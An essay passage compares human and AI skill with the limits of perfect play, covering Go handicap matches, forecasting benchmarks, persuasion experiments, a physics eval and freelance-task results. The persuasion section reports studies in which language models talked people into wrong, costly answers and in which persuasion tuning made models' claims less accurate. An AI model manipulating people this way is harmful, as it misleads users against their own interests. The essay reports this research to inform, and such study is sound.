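Go players measure the gap in strength between two players by the number of handicap stones the weaker one needs to put on the board before the game starts. They used this measure to guess how strong perfect play would be long before Go programs were strong. *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, an online discussion begun by Myers (2005), quotes a Go book that put perfect play three ranks above the top professionals, where a rank is roughly one stone. According to the same book, one professional would not bet his life on a game against God without four stones.

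Myers tried to calculate the gap between professional and perfect play. Professionals who study a lost game afterwards often find a move that would have won it. If they could do this for half of all lost games, a player as good as their joint analysis would beat a professional 75% of the time, which he took to be worth about one and a half stones. He then guessed that perfect play was three times as far above professional play as the analysis was, which gave four and a half stones. Another participant, who had watched a great deal of televised analysis, doubted that it found clear wins so often.

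AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol four games to one in 2016 and Ke Jie three to none in 2017, with no handicap. In January 2018, Fine Art, a program from the Chinese company Tencent, gave Ke a two-stone handicap and still beat him in 77 moves. The International Go Federation's *Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones handicap* reports that the program won 30 of its 34 two-stone games against professionals that week. These were casual online games, with perhaps a minute for each move.

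A more careful test took place in July 2026, when Shin Jinseo, the world's leading player, played three games against the free program KataGo with a two-stone handicap in his favor. He lost the first game, won the second by 4.5 points and won the third by 11.5. In Lantz's *Go Lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse values the handicap at about 18.5 points, so Shin lost only 7 points of that advantage in the last game. The game lasted 221 moves (천, 2026, *신진서, 카타고에 최종국 완승…역전극으로 '인간 희망' 쐈다*), so he lost about a sixteenth of a point on each of his own moves. Morse thinks he gave up some of that deliberately to keep the game simple.

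The conditions favoured Shin. He had five hours plus 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during his turns, according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo also played without the mode that makes it more aggressive in handicap games. Morse says the sponsors hope to repeat the match every year and may give KataGo stronger settings.

Morse believes that KataGo is within one full stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play, because the best programs can barely beat one another and their mistakes are mostly fractions of a point. If Shin needs two stones against KataGo and KataGo needs at most one more against a perfect player, Shin needs about three stones against a perfect player, which is almost exactly the figure in the old book.

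In an even game, Shin would have almost no chance. A lead of 18 points is small on a board with 361 places to play, but a player who reliably gains that much wins practically every time. The gap looks modest in stones, which might suggest that top players are close to the best possible play, but it is overwhelming when measured by winning chances.

Morse's estimate also assumes that the perfect player doesn't know KataGo's weaknesses, and a program like KataGo can do far worse against an opponent that does. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 games out of 15 against a KataGo-based program by using a blind spot that other researchers' software had helped to expose. *Human games* records that he also won after giving the program nine stones. The same trick worked against Leela Zero, a different program. KataGo's developers have since trained it on such positions, and Morse says that the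 obvious versions of the trick no longer work, though he believes many subtler weaknesses remain.

### Forecasting world events

Chess and Go may be unusual. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that in most real-world tasks, human limitations matter less than they do in chess. They think many tasks have a high level of error that no amount of intelligence can remove, and that people are already close to that limit. For example, they predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly when those people work in teams with simple software. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own interests.

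The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench tests the first prediction. Models and people estimate the probability of future events, so nobody can look up the answers. Each forecaster gets a Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. A perfect score is 0, and always forecasting 50% gives 0.25.

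In October 2025, superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, were still more accurate than the best AI model. Their combined forecast scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, adjusted for question difficulty, where lower scores are better. The institute calculated that models were improving by about 0.016 a year and would match the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

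Machines that only matched human forecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted that machines would not get meaningfully ahead. How far ahead they could get depends partly on how accurate any forecast can be. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, the best possible forecast is 70%, and even that gets an average Brier score of 0.21, where 0 is perfect, because nobody can know which way the event will go. Better forecasting can't remove all of this uncertainty, because some of it comes from chaos.

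Nobody knows the lowest average score possible on ForecastBench's questions. If it is 0.07, a perfect forecaster would beat the superforecasters by only 0.011, about half their lead over GPT-4.5, and Narayanan and Kapoor would be right no matter what AI anyone built. If it is 0.03, a perfect forecaster would beat the superforecasters by more than twice that lead. The October 2025 results are consistent with either figure, and later models have far surpassed the ones tested then.

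### Changing people's minds

The evidence on persuasion is less favourable to Narayanan and Kapoor. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues had more than 1,200 people take a quiz while chatting with a partner who tried to steer them towards a particular answer, right or wrong. The partner was either another person, who earned a bonus for succeeding, or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People chose the answer they were steered towards about 68% of the time with the model and about 60% of the time with a human partner.

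The people taking the quiz earned money for correct answers, so when the model talked them into wrong ones, they lost part of their earnings. This is a small-scale case of persuading people to act against their own interests. But the human persuaders were motivated but not trained in persuasion, so a salesman or a barrister might have done better.

*On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which 900 people debated social issues online, some with another participant and some with GPT-4. When GPT-4 received basic personal details about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, the odds that the opponent moved towards its side were about 81% higher than in debates between people. Without those details, its advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. The human debaters were ordinary participants.

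Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, with nearly 77,000 people in Britain, 19 models and 707 political issues. They mainly compared models with each other. Extra training aimed at persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring messages to people's personal details helped little. A model that combined the most effective methods moved people's agreement by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. The methods that made models more persuasive tended to make their claims less accurate.

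A few changes to existing models made them much more persuasive, so those models can't have been at the limit of persuasion. The experiments don't show where that limit is. It probably depends on the listener as well as the speaker, since some people won't change their minds about abortion whoever talks to them. The studies also measured persuasion by people's quiz answers or by how far they moved a slider in a survey, and people have much less to lose by changing those than by handing over their savings.

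Narayanan and Kapoor can still fairly object that none of these experiments used trained persuaders, but that objection is narrower than their general claim that people are already near the limit. If a 2024 model could outdo motivated amateurs by eight percentage points, professionals would have to be much better than those amateurs for the prediction to hold, and later models will have raised the standard professionals need to reach.

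### Physics problems and freelance jobs

Two measurements from late 2026 place the same model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, very differently relative to people. One of them, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, October 2026), tested it on 50 research calculations in theoretical physics. The problems were unpublished, so the model could not have seen the answers in training, and a typical one would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra got 49 final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each.

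Several of the model's answers were first counted as wrong, but the researchers rechecked them and found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors. The test can't record a score above 50 out of 50, so the result gives almost no indication of how much harder a problem the model could have solved. It does show that the model is cheaper and faster than human experts. If a day of an expert's time costs $600, the model is about 200 times cheaper.

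The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on freelance projects that clients had already paid human professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, game development and video animation. Judges decide whether a client would find the AI system's work at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best system met this standard on 2.5% of projects, and systems often produced damaged files or unfinished work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

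In Anthropic's table, GPT-6 Astra, which solved 98% of the physics problems, matched a professional on only about 21% of freelance jobs. A system whose work was as good as the professionals' on average should pass at least half the time, because ties count as passes, so even Claude Fable 5.2 is probably still somewhat below them.

Each physics problem was well defined and had a single correct answer, while a client judges an animation by its look, its timing and whether the file opens. This fits Chilson and Schwitzgebel's forecast that AI systems will have uneven abilities. But the rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months shows how quickly a weakness can shrink. The index will stop being informative once systems approach 100%, as the physics test already has, because neither can register work far better than a professional's.

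### When people guessed well

The Go players' estimate of three or four stones has held up well, while chess players were wrong about the rook. This may be partly because they made their guesses differently. A Go professional can study a lost game for a week and see how much better she could have played. This gives her a lower limit on how far her play could be surpassed, without requiring her to imagine a superior mind. Myers used this method.

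The method misses any mistake that people can't see even with hindsight. The physicists who wrote the faulty solutions for *TheoPhysEval* presumably checked them. Before AlphaGo, Go players had agreed for generations on some opening principles that programs later won without following. The old estimate may therefore be partly due to luck.

People also can't tell how soon a machine will approach the ceiling just by knowing roughly where it is. In 2016 Lee Sedol expected to beat AlphaGo 5–0 or 4–1. He knew how strong the best human players were and may have had a fair idea of how strong perfect play would be, but he misjudged where AlphaGo stood between them.

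People have also improved at both games. Morse considers Shin the strongest player in history, and Shin won the second game of his match partly by choosing a long, complicated opening that fills a corner of the board. He had memorised the correct replies by studying KataGo. Some of the skill beyond the earlier human level was therefore something people could learn from a machine.

### What games can say about other work

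People have studied chess and Go for centuries, with fixed rules and a clear result after every game, yet they fell well short of the best possible play. If they fell that far short in simple, familiar games, it seems unlikely that they are near the limit in biology or economics, where feedback is slower and there is far more to know.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that games aren't a fair sample. Chess requires things brains do badly, such as following long lines of moves without a slip, whereas people have always had to persuade each other. Go weakens this reply a little. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at reading out sequences of moves, and that the program's advantage lay in judging which of two unclear positions was better. Most people would call that intuition, and would have expected humans to be good at it.

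Machines' fast progress at games is a poor guide to how fast they will improve at other work. A program can quickly and cheaply play millions of games against itself and learn the exact result of each one, but it can't run clinical trials that way.

Games also turn small differences in skill into lopsided results. A Go player who gains a sixteenth of a point per move wins nearly every game, but a doctor who is better by a similar margin cures only slightly more patients. Most work is like the doctor's. Financial trading, hacking and war are closer to Go, because one side's gain is the other's loss and a slight but steady advantage can decide the outcome.

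Finally, the people who beat Leela and KataGo started with extra pieces or stones and used them to simplify the game before the program could confuse them. Xiong and Shin could rely on that lead because the rules prevented the program from adding a piece to the board. A company that starts with more money than a cleverer rival has no such guarantee, because the rival can find investors.
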